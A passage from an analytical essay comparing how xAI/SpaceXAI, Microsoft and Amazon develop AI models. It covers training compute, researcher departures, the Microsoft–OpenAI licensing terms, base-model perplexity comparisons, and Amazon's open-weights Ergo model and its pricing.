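| Grok 4 | July 2025 | About 3 trillion | Far more reinforcement learning |
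| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | 1.5 trillion | New base model, Cursor's data |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 1.5 trillion | Longer training of Grok 4.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | September 2026 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Grok 4.8 | In limited testing | 2.5 trillion | New training software |
| Grok 5 | Unreleased | 6 or 10 trillion | Larger base model |

At first the machines produced results quickly. Grok 3 came out five and a half months after the first chips went live, and it helped put xAI among the leaders when the company was less than two years old. That was an achievement, but xAI was following known methods. Other labs had already shown that large-scale pre-training worked, and OpenAI had shown what reinforcement learning could add.

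Grok 4 was a cleaner test of the effect of compute, because its base model was about the same size as Grok 3's. At the launch, xAI said that Grok 4's reinforcement learning had used about ten times as much compute as Grok 3's, which was roughly as much as pre-training used. Epoch AI has estimated Grok 4's total training compute at about 5 × 10^26 operations. That is at least five times what Anthropic used for most of its 2026 models.

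This gave xAI Grok 4, which led one index for four weeks and tied with OpenAI's o3 on another. Grok 4 was particularly good at hard exam questions and mathematics. A computer can check the answers to many such problems, so a company with plenty of chips can train a model on them for a very long time. Extra chips helped much less with long software projects, where good training tasks are harder to build.

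The gains from reinforcement learning also tend to rise with the logarithm of the compute. If ten times the compute adds some number of points, adding that many again takes a hundred times the original amount. Once a lab uses as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, it can't easily multiply its reinforcement learning compute by ten again. Grok 4 had therefore already made the gains that required the least compute.

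Model progress then stalled while construction continued. SpaceX reported capital spending of $12.7 billion for its AI business in 2025 and $7.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Yet Grok 4.3, released in April 2026, scored barely higher than Grok 4 on Epoch's index.

This comparison may be a little unfair to xAI. The model that ran Grok on X that spring had only half a trillion parameters. If that model was Grok 4.3, as seems likely, xAI had matched Grok 4 with about a sixth of the parameters. That would be a big gain in efficiency, though it wouldn't advance the frontier.

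The recovery began with Grok 4.5, the first model the company trained with Cursor (Moon, 2026, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*). At the release, Musk said it performed close to the level of Claude Opus 4.8 and was faster and cheaper (钛媒体, 2026, *Grok 4.5和Claude 4.8，在我电脑里“打”起来了*).

Grok 4.6 followed five weeks later. According to SiliconANGLE, engineers built it by training the earlier model further on an AI-generated dataset meant to improve its reasoning and on what the company called high-quality engineering data. Grok 4.6 tied with Claude Opus 5 for first place on Artificial Analysis' separate index for agents (24/7 Wall St., *Grok 4.6 ties Claude Opus 5 atop the Agentic AI benchmark*, 2026).

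So the company's best results in a year came from a model with half as many parameters as Grok 4. Total parameters are a crude measure of size, but SpaceXAI evidently gained more from better data and methods than it had from a year of extra chips.

### The wait for Grok 5

At an investment conference on November 14, 2025, Musk said Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, handle text, images, video and audio, and have about a 10 percent chance of reaching AGI. Its release was planned for the first quarter of 2026. On April 8, 2026, he said that Colossus II was training seven models at once, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion, but he didn't say which would become Grok 5. According to 新智元, Grok 5 still wasn't out by early December, and the company hadn't published its final size or training compute.

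Smaller promises have slipped too. In June Musk said the company would release a new model, trained from scratch, every month for the rest of the year. In September he said Grok 4.8 would finish training that week. On November 10, eight weeks later, he announced that it had completed pre-training and entered reinforcement learning, and said he wasn't impressed with its current state (EconoTimes, *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout*, 2026).

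Musk's main explanation is that the team was rewriting its software. In December he said that engineers had spent six to eight months rebuilding the programs for training, reinforcement learning and running finished models in C and C++. Some had previously worked on SpaceX's Starlink satellites and Starship rocket. The new code replaces JAX, a Google tool for running calculations across many chips, and SGLang, a popular program for running language models. The team also extensively changed the sample answers for supervised fine-tuning.

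The rewrite could be worthwhile. If it let the chips work at 50 percent of their top speed instead of 40, the gain would equal 25 percent more chips, or about 370,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus II, without any new buildings. But SpaceXAI has to find the bugs in its own code by itself, whereas thousands of other people have already found bugs in JAX and SGLang.

A shortage of machines is a much less likely cause of the delay. Suppose the 10-trillion-parameter model uses 500 billion parameters for each token and trains on 50 trillion tokens. Pre-training would take

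6 × (5 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^13) = 1.5 × 10^26 operations

A quarter of today's Colossus II could do that in about 12 days. The real run would take longer because the site was smaller in the spring and very large models are harder to spread across chips. But even a run ten times the size would take only about four months, and Grok 5 is already at least eight months late.

The most widely repeated forecast for Grok 5 also dates from November 10. A user on X asked Musk whether Grok 4.8 could beat Claude Opus 5.5. Musk said it couldn't and called Opus 5.5 a masterpiece, but he thought Grok 5 should beat it, perhaps in two or three months. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026) and 新智元 both rely on Musk's posts, so they don't independently support his forecast, and neither gives test results for Grok 5.

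Musk's admission about Grok 4.8 is fairly good evidence, because he had a strong incentive to say the opposite. He had also been modest about Grok 4.7 in September, when he said it was level with Opus 5.0 but still needed work on images and other non-text material. His release dates are much less reliable.

Even if Musk is right this time, Grok 5 wouldn't pass Opus 5.5 until January or February 2027, about four months after Anthropic released it. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 the day before he made the forecast. Unless the leading labs had stopped by then, beating Opus 5.5 probably wouldn't put SpaceXAI in the lead.

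### The researchers who left

Musk founded xAI in March 2023 with 11 researchers, several of them well suited to the job. Jimmy Ba had co-invented Adam, a standard method for adjusting a model's parameters during training. Greg Yang had worked on using small models to find settings that also work for large ones, which can save a lab from expensive mistakes.

All 11 had left by the end of March 2026. About half left around the time of a reorganisation in February, and two more left in early March, during an audit by SpaceX and Tesla. In September 2025 the company had also laid off 500 people from what was then its largest team, which labelled and checked its training data.

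SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion. Michael Nicolls, a senior manager from Starlink, became xAI's president in April, and the company restructured the Grok team again in May. It changed its name to SpaceXAI in July. On October 4, Musk said it would become SpaceXSI, after President Trump called for a shift to the term "super intelligence" (Chu (2026), in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*). Some news reports still called it xAI in November.

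Cursor, which had already trained its own coding model, Composer, replaced some of the lost expertise. Under an agreement from April 2026, SpaceX supplied computing power, and Cursor contributed staff, data, software and know-how. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August, and Cursor's Michael Truell now runs product development at the combined AI business.

Grok 4.5's base model, V9, finished training in late May, two months after the last co-founder left, so people who had already gone may well have made some of the important decisions about its design. Grok 4.8 and Grok 5 will therefore be better tests of the present team, and Grok 4.8 has had a slow start.

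Some of xAI's earlier progress came from distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. In April 2026, during his court case against OpenAI, Musk said that xAI had "partly" used distillation from OpenAI's models to develop Grok, and argued that AI companies generally do this to one another. xAI therefore found another lab's outputs useful despite having one of the world's largest computers.

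### Too little research depth or an untried model

xAI's record from July 2025 to April 2026 is strong evidence that compute alone isn't enough to produce frontier models. The company had more chips in one place than almost anyone, spent billions on more, and still fell well behind. It then recovered with a smaller model, a new partner and better data. SpaceXAI also rents much of its capacity to Anthropic, which suggests that a lack of chips isn't the main thing holding Grok back.

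Musk's defenders can reply that SpaceXAI's approach hasn't been fully tested, because none of its released models is as large as Colossus II allows. A base model with 6 or 10 trillion parameters might let reinforcement learning achieve much more. Meta's larger base model did seem to help Muse Wonder on tasks that Meta hadn't targeted. But OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored below the older o1 despite its size, so a larger base model may not be enough.

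SpaceXAI must have some research depth to have come within 2 points of the top of the main Artificial Analysis index in August. It can probably catch up in bursts but has trouble keeping up the pace, partly because it keeps changing its staff and software. A very good Grok 5 would weaken that conclusion. If Grok 5 disappoints, it will be hard to keep blaming a lack of scale.

Fast construction would make little difference in a pause of a few months, since SpaceXAI already has more chips than it uses for Grok. It could matter a great deal over several years, because SpaceXAI could add data centres sooner than its competitors and run far more experiments. SpaceXAI would still need to keep a research team together long enough to learn from those experiments.

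## Microsoft: rights to OpenAI's technology and models of its own

Meta hired researchers from OpenAI, and xAI trained Grok partly on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Microsoft's contract with OpenAI lets it use the models themselves until the end of 2032. If OpenAI stopped training, Microsoft would still have the models OpenAI had already released, and it might be able to develop them further.

Microsoft is also building large models of its own, which it could use if its contract with OpenAI turns out to grant fewer rights than it appears to.

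### What the two agreements cover

Microsoft has put more than $13 billion into OpenAI since 2019, according to Fortune (2025). The companies signed a new agreement on October 28, 2025, as part of OpenAI's restructuring, and OpenAI (2025) described it in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*. They revised it six months later, and both posted the same short summary of the changes on April 27, 2026. The contracts are secret, so the table compares only what the companies announced.

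| Subject | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models and products | Licence through 2032, including models made after AGI | Licence through 2032 |
| Exclusivity | Exclusive until AGI | Non-exclusive |
| Research methods | Until a panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not in the summary |
| Declaring AGI | An independent panel has to verify it | Not in the summary |
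| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue until a panel verifies AGI | A share through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's own work on AGI | Allowed, with a compute limit if it uses OpenAI's technology | Not in the summary |

The licence for models and products is the valuable part. Microsoft uses it to put OpenAI's models into Copilot, its AI assistant, without negotiating again for each new model. The October agreement extended the licence to models that OpenAI makes after reaching AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails", but neither company has explained what those guardrails are.

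Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods are a separate category and end earlier. PPC Land, a trade news site, reports that this category covers the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop its models and any models intended only for internal use or research. It excludes model weights, network designs, and the code for running and fine-tuning models, which Microsoft keeps rights to under other provisions. Microsoft therefore has fairly secure rights to GPT-6.2 Astra but much less secure rights to the unreleased model OpenAI had in November.

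The AGI clause used to worry Microsoft. Before October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide that it had reached AGI, and Microsoft could then lose its rights. Windows Central mentions claims that OpenAI was considering declaring AGI early, based on a coding agent that could outdo an advanced human programmer. Under the October terms, a panel of independent experts has to agree that OpenAI has reached AGI.

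This clause may matter soon, because OpenAI thinks GPT-6 Astra probably marks the start of AGI. OpenAI's opinion alone doesn't affect Microsoft's rights. But if the panel agreed, the October terms would immediately end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's research methods, perhaps four years early, though Microsoft would keep the models.

It's unclear how much of this survived the April revision. OpenAI's payments now continue regardless of its technology's progress, which suggests the companies wanted to stop arguing about AGI where money was concerned. They may have dropped the panel altogether, or kept it for research methods without mentioning it.

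Microsoft gave up exclusivity after a dispute over Amazon. In February 2026 OpenAI made Amazon's cloud the only outside distributor of Frontier, its platform for managing teams of AI agents, and Amazon said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft talked about challenging the deal but didn't sue, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), an independent analyst firm. In a joint statement at the time, Microsoft and OpenAI said their October terms were unchanged, but two months later they changed them to let OpenAI sell its products through any cloud company. The products still come to Microsoft's cloud first in most cases. OpenAI could presumably also license its weights to a second firm, such as Amazon, which would then be in much the same position as Microsoft.

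The last row of the table matters most for Microsoft's own models. Its earlier contract barred it from pursuing AGI by itself and, according to Suleyman, limited how large a model it could train. Since October 2025 it has been free to "independently pursue AGI alone or in partnership with third parties", according to the agreement quoted in *OpenAI has an AGI problem*. However, if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before anyone had declared AGI, its models would have to stay under certain compute thresholds.

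The companies haven't published the thresholds, but they described them as significantly larger than the systems behind the leading models of that time. The thresholds are therefore probably above Grok 4's roughly 5 × 10^26 operations, which is far more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models took. They are unlikely to constrain Microsoft unless training runs become much larger.

### If OpenAI stopped training

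Using a model is much easier than improving it. Microsoft has what it needs to use GPT-6.2 Astra: the weights, the code that runs them and enough chips.

To make a better model, Microsoft would also need good training tasks, programs to score the attempts, and people who know which changes have already failed. Even full access to OpenAI's documents wouldn't give Microsoft the staff who wrote them. Neither public summary mentions OpenAI's training data or its reinforcement learning tasks. These may count as research methods, in which case Microsoft's access to them could end with a panel verdict. The contract may also leave them out.

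Microsoft can probably do some further training on OpenAI's weights. It has rights to the fine-tuning code, and the compute limit would make little sense if Microsoft weren't allowed to build on OpenAI's technology. But it's unclear from the summaries whether Microsoft could train GPT-6.2 Astra with reinforcement learning for months and sell the result under its own name. It's also unclear how soon OpenAI has to hand over a finished model, or whether it has to hand over one it decides not to release.

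If the contract does allow it, Microsoft would be improving a finished model while its base model stayed the same. There is some evidence on how much that can help. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared open-weights reasoning models whose base models were equally good at predicting text. Later models still scored higher on the Epoch index, with scores rising about 52 percent as fast as the open-weights frontier (confidence interval 35 to 75 percent).

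If OpenAI alone stopped and the other labs continued at full speed, a company that improved OpenAI's last model at 52 percent of that speed would be nearly six months behind them after a year. The gap would be three months at one end of Ivanov's range and eight at the other. So the licence would keep Microsoft near the frontier for perhaps half a year, after which it would need a better base model.

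A pause by all three leading labs would be more favorable to Microsoft. It would start level with OpenAI's best released model and so skip the months Meta would spend catching up. Ivanov's figure comes from a period when developers of open models could learn from the leading labs, so it makes sense to lower it for a pause. At a quarter of the old speed, Microsoft would end the year three months ahead of where OpenAI stopped, which is between the two and four months calculated for Meta.

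However, a three-month lead would be fragile. If OpenAI's best unreleased model is already three months ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, and Microsoft can't get it, Microsoft would spend the whole year catching up to where OpenAI was before the pause. Ivanov also isn't sure that the result applies to closed models.

Microsoft could also benefit if OpenAI slowed but kept releasing models, because it could train each new one further. It might then be slightly ahead of OpenAI's public model most of the time, without ever having made a frontier model from scratch. That lead would hardly count, because it would depend entirely on OpenAI's next release.

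### The superintelligence team

Suleyman co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and later started Inflection AI, which made a chatbot called Pi. Microsoft hired him and most of Inflection's staff in March 2024. In 2025 it recruited more than 20 people from Google DeepMind. After the October agreement lifted the old restriction, Suleyman announced a superintelligence team. In March 2026 Microsoft moved its Copilot products to a new group so that he could concentrate on models.

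Ali Farhadi, who now leads the team, used to run the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research lab in Seattle. Microsoft has since hired more of the institute's former researchers. Ai2 is known for OLMo, a family of language models that it released together with their training data, code and intermediate versions. Its researchers gained useful experience by handling every step of making a model themselves, but OLMo models are far smaller than frontier models.

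The team's early models were modest. MAI-1-preview, a text model released in August 2025 alongside a speech model, was trained on about 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Microsoft made a more serious attempt in June 2026, when it launched seven models at its Build conference. The Stack noted that five of the seven were updates of existing Microsoft models, and saw the launch as a sign that Microsoft didn't want to replace its dependence on OpenAI with a similar dependence on Anthropic.

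The most important of the seven was MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model that uses 35 billion parameters per token and that Microsoft called medium-sized. Microsoft AI's *Building a hill-climbing machine* reports that people preferred it to Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the company's blind comparisons.

Microsoft AI (2026) reports that the team collected and processed all of the model's pre-training data itself, used no open training datasets, and tried to remove text written by AI. It also didn't distil other companies' models. This is better evidence of independence than a high score would be, because Microsoft can legally use OpenAI's models and chose not to take that shortcut. The choice also makes Microsoft's progress look slower than it might have been. If Microsoft badly wanted to catch up, it could start training on answers from stronger models wherever its contracts allowed.

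### MAI-Base-2

Microsoft AI (2026) announced MAI-Base-2 on October 15 in *Frontier Pre-training at Microsoft AI*. The model is a mixture of experts with 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 80 billion of them for each token. Faisal (2026) reports in *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard* that pre-training took 38 days on 16,000 Nvidia GB200 chips.

That is enough to estimate the training compute. If each chip managed 10^15 useful operations a second, the run took about

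16,000 × 10^15 × 38 × 86,400 ≈ 5.3 × 10^25 operations

or half of 10^26. It is a small run for a company of this size. The chips are equivalent to roughly 40,000 H100s, about 5 percent of the capacity of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta.

Suleyman told staff that the model beat GPT-5.6 Sol's base model, code-named Spud, with a quarter of the compute. If that is accurate, OpenAI used about 2 × 10^26 operations on Spud.

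### How to compare two base models

Most of the usual tests don't suit a base model, so researchers measure how well it predicts text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the method with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". Do the same for every token in a large collection of text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results:

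log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln(p)

N is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perfect predictor would score zero. This is the same quantity as pre-training loss.

The comparison is fair only if both models are tested on the same text and split it into tokens in the same way. A model that splits words into smaller pieces makes more predictions, and many of them are easy, which lowers its average. The text must also be new to both models, because otherwise one may have memorised it.

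A bigger obstacle for most companies is that they can't access the leading labs' base models. Microsoft can get around this with its inside knowledge of OpenAI's. Meta and Amazon can only guess how far their base models are behind Spud, while Microsoft can measure the gap, see which kinds of text its model predicts badly, and work on those.

In November Microsoft made part of the comparison public. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models and proposed it as a common measure for safety limits. Suleyman replied the same day with Microsoft's results on OpenAI's test set, which is internal OpenAI code. The table combines these results with the OpenAI figures in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column converts each score into an average probability for the correct token, e^(−score).

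| Base model | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| MAI-Base-1 (Microsoft) | 0.878 | 42% |
| MAI-Base-2 (Microsoft) | 0.819 | 44% |
| OpenAI model with major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |

(The average is a geometric mean. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used an older way of splitting text into tokens, and OpenAI may not have corrected for that.)

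Suleyman was more cautious in public than he had been with his staff. He said MAI-Base-2 was "in the same ballpark" as the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol, but didn't say it was better. Both statements can be true, since the private tests probably covered more kinds of text. But a reader who has seen only the October version should lower their estimate a little.

Spud also wasn't new when Microsoft matched it. OpenAI had finished pre-training it about seven months earlier, in March 2026, according to *The Sol Also Rises*. OpenAI's newest models are below 0.8. MAI-Base-2 is 0.059 behind the model that produced the results in mathematics, which is about four and a half months of progress at OpenAI's recent rate of improvement, which Cotra and Denain put at about 0.156 a year. Microsoft's base models are therefore about four to seven months behind, a respectable position for a team that could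 not legally try until late 2025.

The same delay makes the compute saving somewhat less impressive. Ho and colleagues estimate a sixfold saving each year. At that rate, a lab that only kept up with the field would have needed about a third of Spud's compute by October, whereas Microsoft says it needed a quarter.

Suleyman also claimed that the new model needs only a twelfth of the computation of a DeepSeek model. Microsoft's public comparison was with DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base. The claim must mean that Microsoft's method would need a twelfth of the compute to reach the same loss, because MAI-Base-2's actual training run was several times larger than DeepSeek's.

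Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) shows how to work out such a number. Magic, a coding start-up, trained a series of models with the same recipe and increasing amounts of compute, measured each model's loss on text kept out of training, and drew a curve through the results. It then found the point on the curve where its loss would equal DeepSeek's and compared the compute at that point with the compute DeepSeek had used. Because models split text into tokens differently, it measured loss per byte rather than per token.

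Magic got a factor of 48 on private code, 45 on research papers and 127 on worked mathematics problems, all against the same DeepSeek model. So the factor can change almost threefold with the choice of text. And if a small start-up can beat DeepSeek by a factor of about 50, Microsoft's factor of 12 doesn't show that it has caught up with OpenAI's methods.

Some of the improvement over MAI-Base-1 also came from more compute. MAI-Base-1 was trained on about 30 trillion tokens with 35 billion active parameters, which took roughly 6 × 10^24 operations. MAI-Base-2 used more than eight times as many.

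### Why a better base model may not make a better assistant

Log-perplexity doesn't measure what a model gains from post-training or from the software that helps it carry out tasks. A model's log-perplexity is the same whether it reasons for an hour before answering or answers immediately.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's base models barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Nearly all of its progress in that time came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar log-perplexity, yet GPT-5.5 is a far better agent. If Microsoft's post-training were a year behind OpenAI's, its assistant could be much worse than GPT-5.6 Sol even with a base model as good as Spud.

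OpenAI admits that the measure's test set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement. The test set is also all code, so a model trained on more code could do well on it and be worse at predicting everything else.

There isn't much direct evidence about Microsoft's post-training. When Microsoft launched seven more models on November 17, a month after it finished MAI-Base-2, its reasoning model was still MAI-Thinking-1, from June. A month isn't long to post-train a model of that size, so the delay isn't a bad sign yet. The coding models it released don't show whether Microsoft can build a top general model.

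A better base model still helps, because reinforcement learning can only reward a model for something it does at least occasionally, and a model that has learned more in pre-training will succeed at more tasks. Many post-training methods are also widely known, so Microsoft doesn't have to rediscover what OpenAI found with o1. But it does have to build thousands of good tasks and train a very large model on them without the training going wrong, and it has less practice at that than Meta or OpenAI.

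### Successor or dependant

The case for Microsoft as the natural successor is that it has legal rights to OpenAI's models, a base model of its own that is at most about half a year behind, and some of the largest data centres in the world. If OpenAI paused, Microsoft could serve customers with OpenAI's last model for years, so it would not have to rush its own. If the licence permits, its researchers could also use that model to write code and run experiments. No other follower is as well protected if one part of its plan fails.

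Critics can reply that most of these assets come from OpenAI. The licence loses value every month that OpenAI produces nothing new, and it doesn't include OpenAI's researchers. Access to research methods, the part of the deal that would help most with making new discoveries, may end before the other parts or may already have ended. Microsoft has had privileged access to OpenAI's work for years and still needs it for many of its best products, though this is partly because of the old contract.

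MAI-Base-2 weakens the critics' argument but doesn't refute it. Microsoft trained the model on its own data, apparently without OpenAI's methods, and nearly matched a base model that OpenAI was still using in its products. But Microsoft was catching up, and nothing it has published so far looks like a new method that another lab would want to copy. Suleyman's team could have such a method and be keeping it secret. The team could also have learned some of what it knows by looking at OpenAI's models, and outsiders can't tell which parts.

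Microsoft is probably the follower least likely to fall behind in a pause, because it could stay at the level of OpenAI's last release whatever happened to its own models. Its chance of moving past that level looks no better than Meta's. To do so, it would have to turn a good base model into a finished one, work that it has barely started to show.

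## Amazon: from the Nova models to Ergo

Microsoft can use OpenAI's models while it builds its own, but Amazon has no known rights of that kind. Amazon does have more money to spend than almost any other company, its own chips and a huge cloud business, yet its models trailed those of the leading labs for three years. It is therefore a good test of whether a rich company can fail to reach the frontier, and whether it can recover.

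### From the AGI group to Nova 2

In 2023 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, put Rohit Prasad in charge of a new group to work on artificial general intelligence. Prasad had been the head scientist for Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. That November Reuters reported that the group was training a model code-named Olympus, with two trillion parameters. Amazon never released a model under that name.

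Instead, in December 2024 it launched Nova, a family of models for text, images and video. Amazon's technical report, *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (Langford, Shah and colleagues, 2025), claimed that the models offered "frontier intelligence" and low prices. Amazon built different kinds of models partly to meet demand from its own teams. Prasad told Fortune (2024) that the Prime Video team wanted to recap seasons of its shows, and that the advertising business needed models that could generate videos.

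Amazon also opened an AGI Lab in San Francisco that month, led by David Luan, a co-founder of the AI agent start-up Adept. The lab's first product was Nova Act, which carries out tasks in a web browser. A year later, Amazon (2025) reported that early customers had used Nova Act to build browser workflows that were 90 percent reliable.

Nova 2 came out in December 2025. The Decoder's *Amazon's Nova 2 undercuts OpenAI and Google on price* reports that a preview of Nova 2 Pro gained 30 points on Artificial Analysis's index but still trailed the leading models. Running the index's tests cost about $662 with Nova 2 Pro, compared with $817 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and $1,201 with Gemini 3 Pro. The Nova 2 family also included Omni, which could take in text, images, video and audio, and Sonic, which held spoken conversations.

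### DeSantis takes over

Jassy reorganised the work the same month. Prasad left, and Peter DeSantis, who had spent most of his career building Amazon's cloud infrastructure, took over AI models, custom chips and quantum computing. Pieter Abbeel, who had joined Amazon in 2024 through its deal for the robotics start-up Covariant, became head of the Frontier Model Research team.

Abbeel has an excellent record as a researcher. At Berkeley he co-wrote a 2015 paper on a reinforcement learning method that OpenAI later simplified and used to train ChatGPT. He also co-wrote the 2020 paper that made diffusion models, which turn random noise into pictures, good enough to compete with older image generators. Many other labs adopted these methods. But he did this work in a university group, and it doesn't show that his team at Amazon can find new methods for training very large language models.

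In June 2026 DeSantis told CNBC that, on the biggest and hardest jobs, Amazon's models "haven't been at the very frontier". He hoped Amazon would be "in the conversation about leading models in the coming year" (Stan, 2026, *Amazon AI chief admits models lag OpenAI and Anthropic*). That is a modest target, since Amazon could meet it without having the best model.

Six weeks later, on July 28, Business Insider reported that Amazon was winding down most of Nova, including Premier, the most capable of the original models, as well as Omni, the Reel video generator and the Canvas image generator (summarised in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Amazon Winds Down Most Flagship AI Models in Strategy Overhaul*, 2026). Some employees called the new status "KTLO", for "keep the lights on". Amazon had already shut the AGI Lab and laid off staff (Constantin, *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models*, 2026). It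 moved the resources to Abbeel's team.

Work on Ergo began long before the July cuts, though the cuts look like the start of Amazon's recovery. Matt Wood, the cloud business's chief AI and technology officer, described Ergo as the first model from a new "production line". Amazon had begun building that line about 11 months before the December launch, according to *Amazon is entering the AI price wars* (Fried, 2026). The work therefore started around New Year, just after DeSantis took over. The cuts came more than halfway through, so they probably helped Amazon finish Ergo but can't explain why Amazon started it.

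### Why the earlier models fell short

Herrera writes that Amazon's AI strategy has lacked some focus over the years. By the end of 2025 it was making models for text, speech, images, video and web browsing. Each of these needs its own data, tests and specialists, and a breakthrough in generating video does little to improve a coding agent. The insiders behind the July reports also described Amazon's computing power as limited, which would have made it harder to support so many projects at once.

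Mihail Eric, a former Alexa researcher, had blamed the organisation in an essay in June 2024. He wrote that getting access to internal data could take weeks, that experiments had little computing power, and that small teams in different places sometimes worked on the same problem without coordinating. Eric left Amazon before the AGI group existed, so he wasn't describing Nova. But Prasad came from Alexa, and habits like these can easily persist after a reorganisation.

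Amazon may also have had little reason to try harder. When it launched Nova, it had already invested $8 billion in Anthropic and was betting that customers would want a choice of models, because there was "never going to be one tool" for everything (Fortune (2024)). A company with that view needs only a decent model at a good price.

The evidence is probably strongest for lack of focus, because Amazon's managers tried to fix it and a much better model followed. But Amazon had also changed its leaders and was buying chips very quickly, so it is hard to say how much each change contributed. Lack of money is the least convincing explanation, because xAI reached the top of a major index in July 2025, when it was two years old and much poorer than Amazon.

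### How Amazon built Ergo

Ergo is a mixture-of-experts model with 1.1 trillion parameters, but it uses only 55 billion (5 percent) for each token. It can take in a million tokens at once and write up to 128,000 in reply, according to Millward (2026), in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*.

A model of this shape doesn't need an enormous training run. If Amazon pre-trained Ergo on 30 trillion tokens, to take a plausible number, the run took

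6 × (5.5 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) ≈ 10^25 operations

or a tenth of 10^26. With 32,000 H100-equivalents that is about nine days of work. Even with three times as many tokens it would take less than a month. The final run can't have been what held Amazon back, though the experiments before it might have been.

Amazon post-trained Ergo partly on its own Trainium chips. It wants to sell more of them, so it would surely have said so if it had also pre-trained its flagship model on them. Amazon therefore probably did most of the pre-training on Nvidia chips. If that guess is right, its research team doesn't yet get the full benefit of the company's own hardware.

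Companies sometimes train another developer's open-weights model further and release it under a new name, which doesn't show that they can make a good base model. Gillin (2026), in *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads*, describes Ergo as "built from scratch". Those are the reporter's words, but there is good reason to believe them, because anyone can download Ergo and compare it with other open models. If Amazon had started from one of these, Ergo's layers would be the same sizes and many of its parameters would still be close to the original's. Amazon would be especially embarrassed to be caught building on a Chinese model, because it is selling Ergo as an American alternative.

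Training a model from scratch doesn't rule out distillation. Amazon could have trained a new network partly on other models' answers, which outsiders would find much harder to detect from the weights. Ergo's uneven scores don't show whether it did, because ordinary training on similar problems could also have produced them.

### Why Amazon gave it away

The licence lets companies run, modify and redistribute Ergo and build it into commercial products for free, as long as they follow Amazon's rules on acceptable use. Many of the strongest open models come from China. DeSantis said at the launch that customers wanted a competitive open model "from a partner they trust", and Millward reports that they were worried about security, regulation and whether a supplier might cut them off.

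Demand for open models has grown quickly. At Databricks, a data company whose software routes requests to many models, open models' share of tokens rose from 7.3 percent in July to 30.9 percent in November.

As Fried points out, Amazon can give the model away and still make money by running it. A start-up that sells access to its model loses revenue when customers can get the model free. Amazon mostly sells computing, so a good free model gives people another reason to rent its machines.

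Running Ergo anywhere else isn't easy. The smallest official version is a 626-gigabyte file, according to Gupta in *Amazon’s Ergo puts a price on keeping AI data in house*. That is about 4.6 bits per parameter, so Amazon must have compressed it heavily from the usual 16. It still needs a server with eight high-end Nvidia chips, which costs $400,000 to $500,000. In one test, running Ergo privately cost about twice as much as using it through Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models. A bank with very sensitive data might accept that, but most customers will probably rent Ergo from Amazon.

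### Cheap and fast, or the most capable

On Bedrock, Ergo costs $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra cost eight times as much for input and about 13 times as much for output. Ergo generates more than 400 tokens a second, and a version called Ergo Turbo generates up to 2,200 on a new pair of Amazon chips.

Mike Gualtieri, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Herrera that Ergo keeps Amazon competing in AI models but "doesn't leapfrog anyone". Amazon often makes its own version of something it already sells from other suppliers, and Gualtieri sees Ergo as another example of this. LeMagIT's *Amazon Ergo* (2026) similarly argues that Amazon wants its own models to be good enough and open enough for itself and its customers.

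The scores fit this view. DeSantis said at the launch that Ergo was "not quite as good" as the latest closed models but was close. It scores 38 on the Artificial Analysis index, according to an article in The Register that Gupta cites, while the Chinese open model Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47. Meta's Muse Ember, a small model whose main attraction is its low price, scored 36 in November.

Ergo isn't much cheaper than Kimi, either. In Amazon's own tests on its private coding tasks, Ergo took 14.3 minutes and cost $1.41 per task, while Kimi took 21.7 minutes and cost $1.58. For a customer who doesn't mind using a Chinese model, the main reason to choose Ergo would be its speed.

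Amazon's executives talk about more than price. Wood told Fried that the company had "high ambition for Ergo itself and future models", and the team's name, Frontier Model Research, also suggests that it is meant to do more than make cheap models. Wood also argued that speed can improve results, because an agent works in loops of writing, testing and correcting, and a faster model completes more loops in the same time.

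Some arithmetic shows how much this could help. Ergo succeeds on about 20.5 percent of the tasks in Amazon's Ultra Long Horizon test. Turbo is 5.5 times as fast, so it could make five attempts in the time that the standard version takes for one. If the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

1 − (1 − 0.205)^5 ≈ 68 percent

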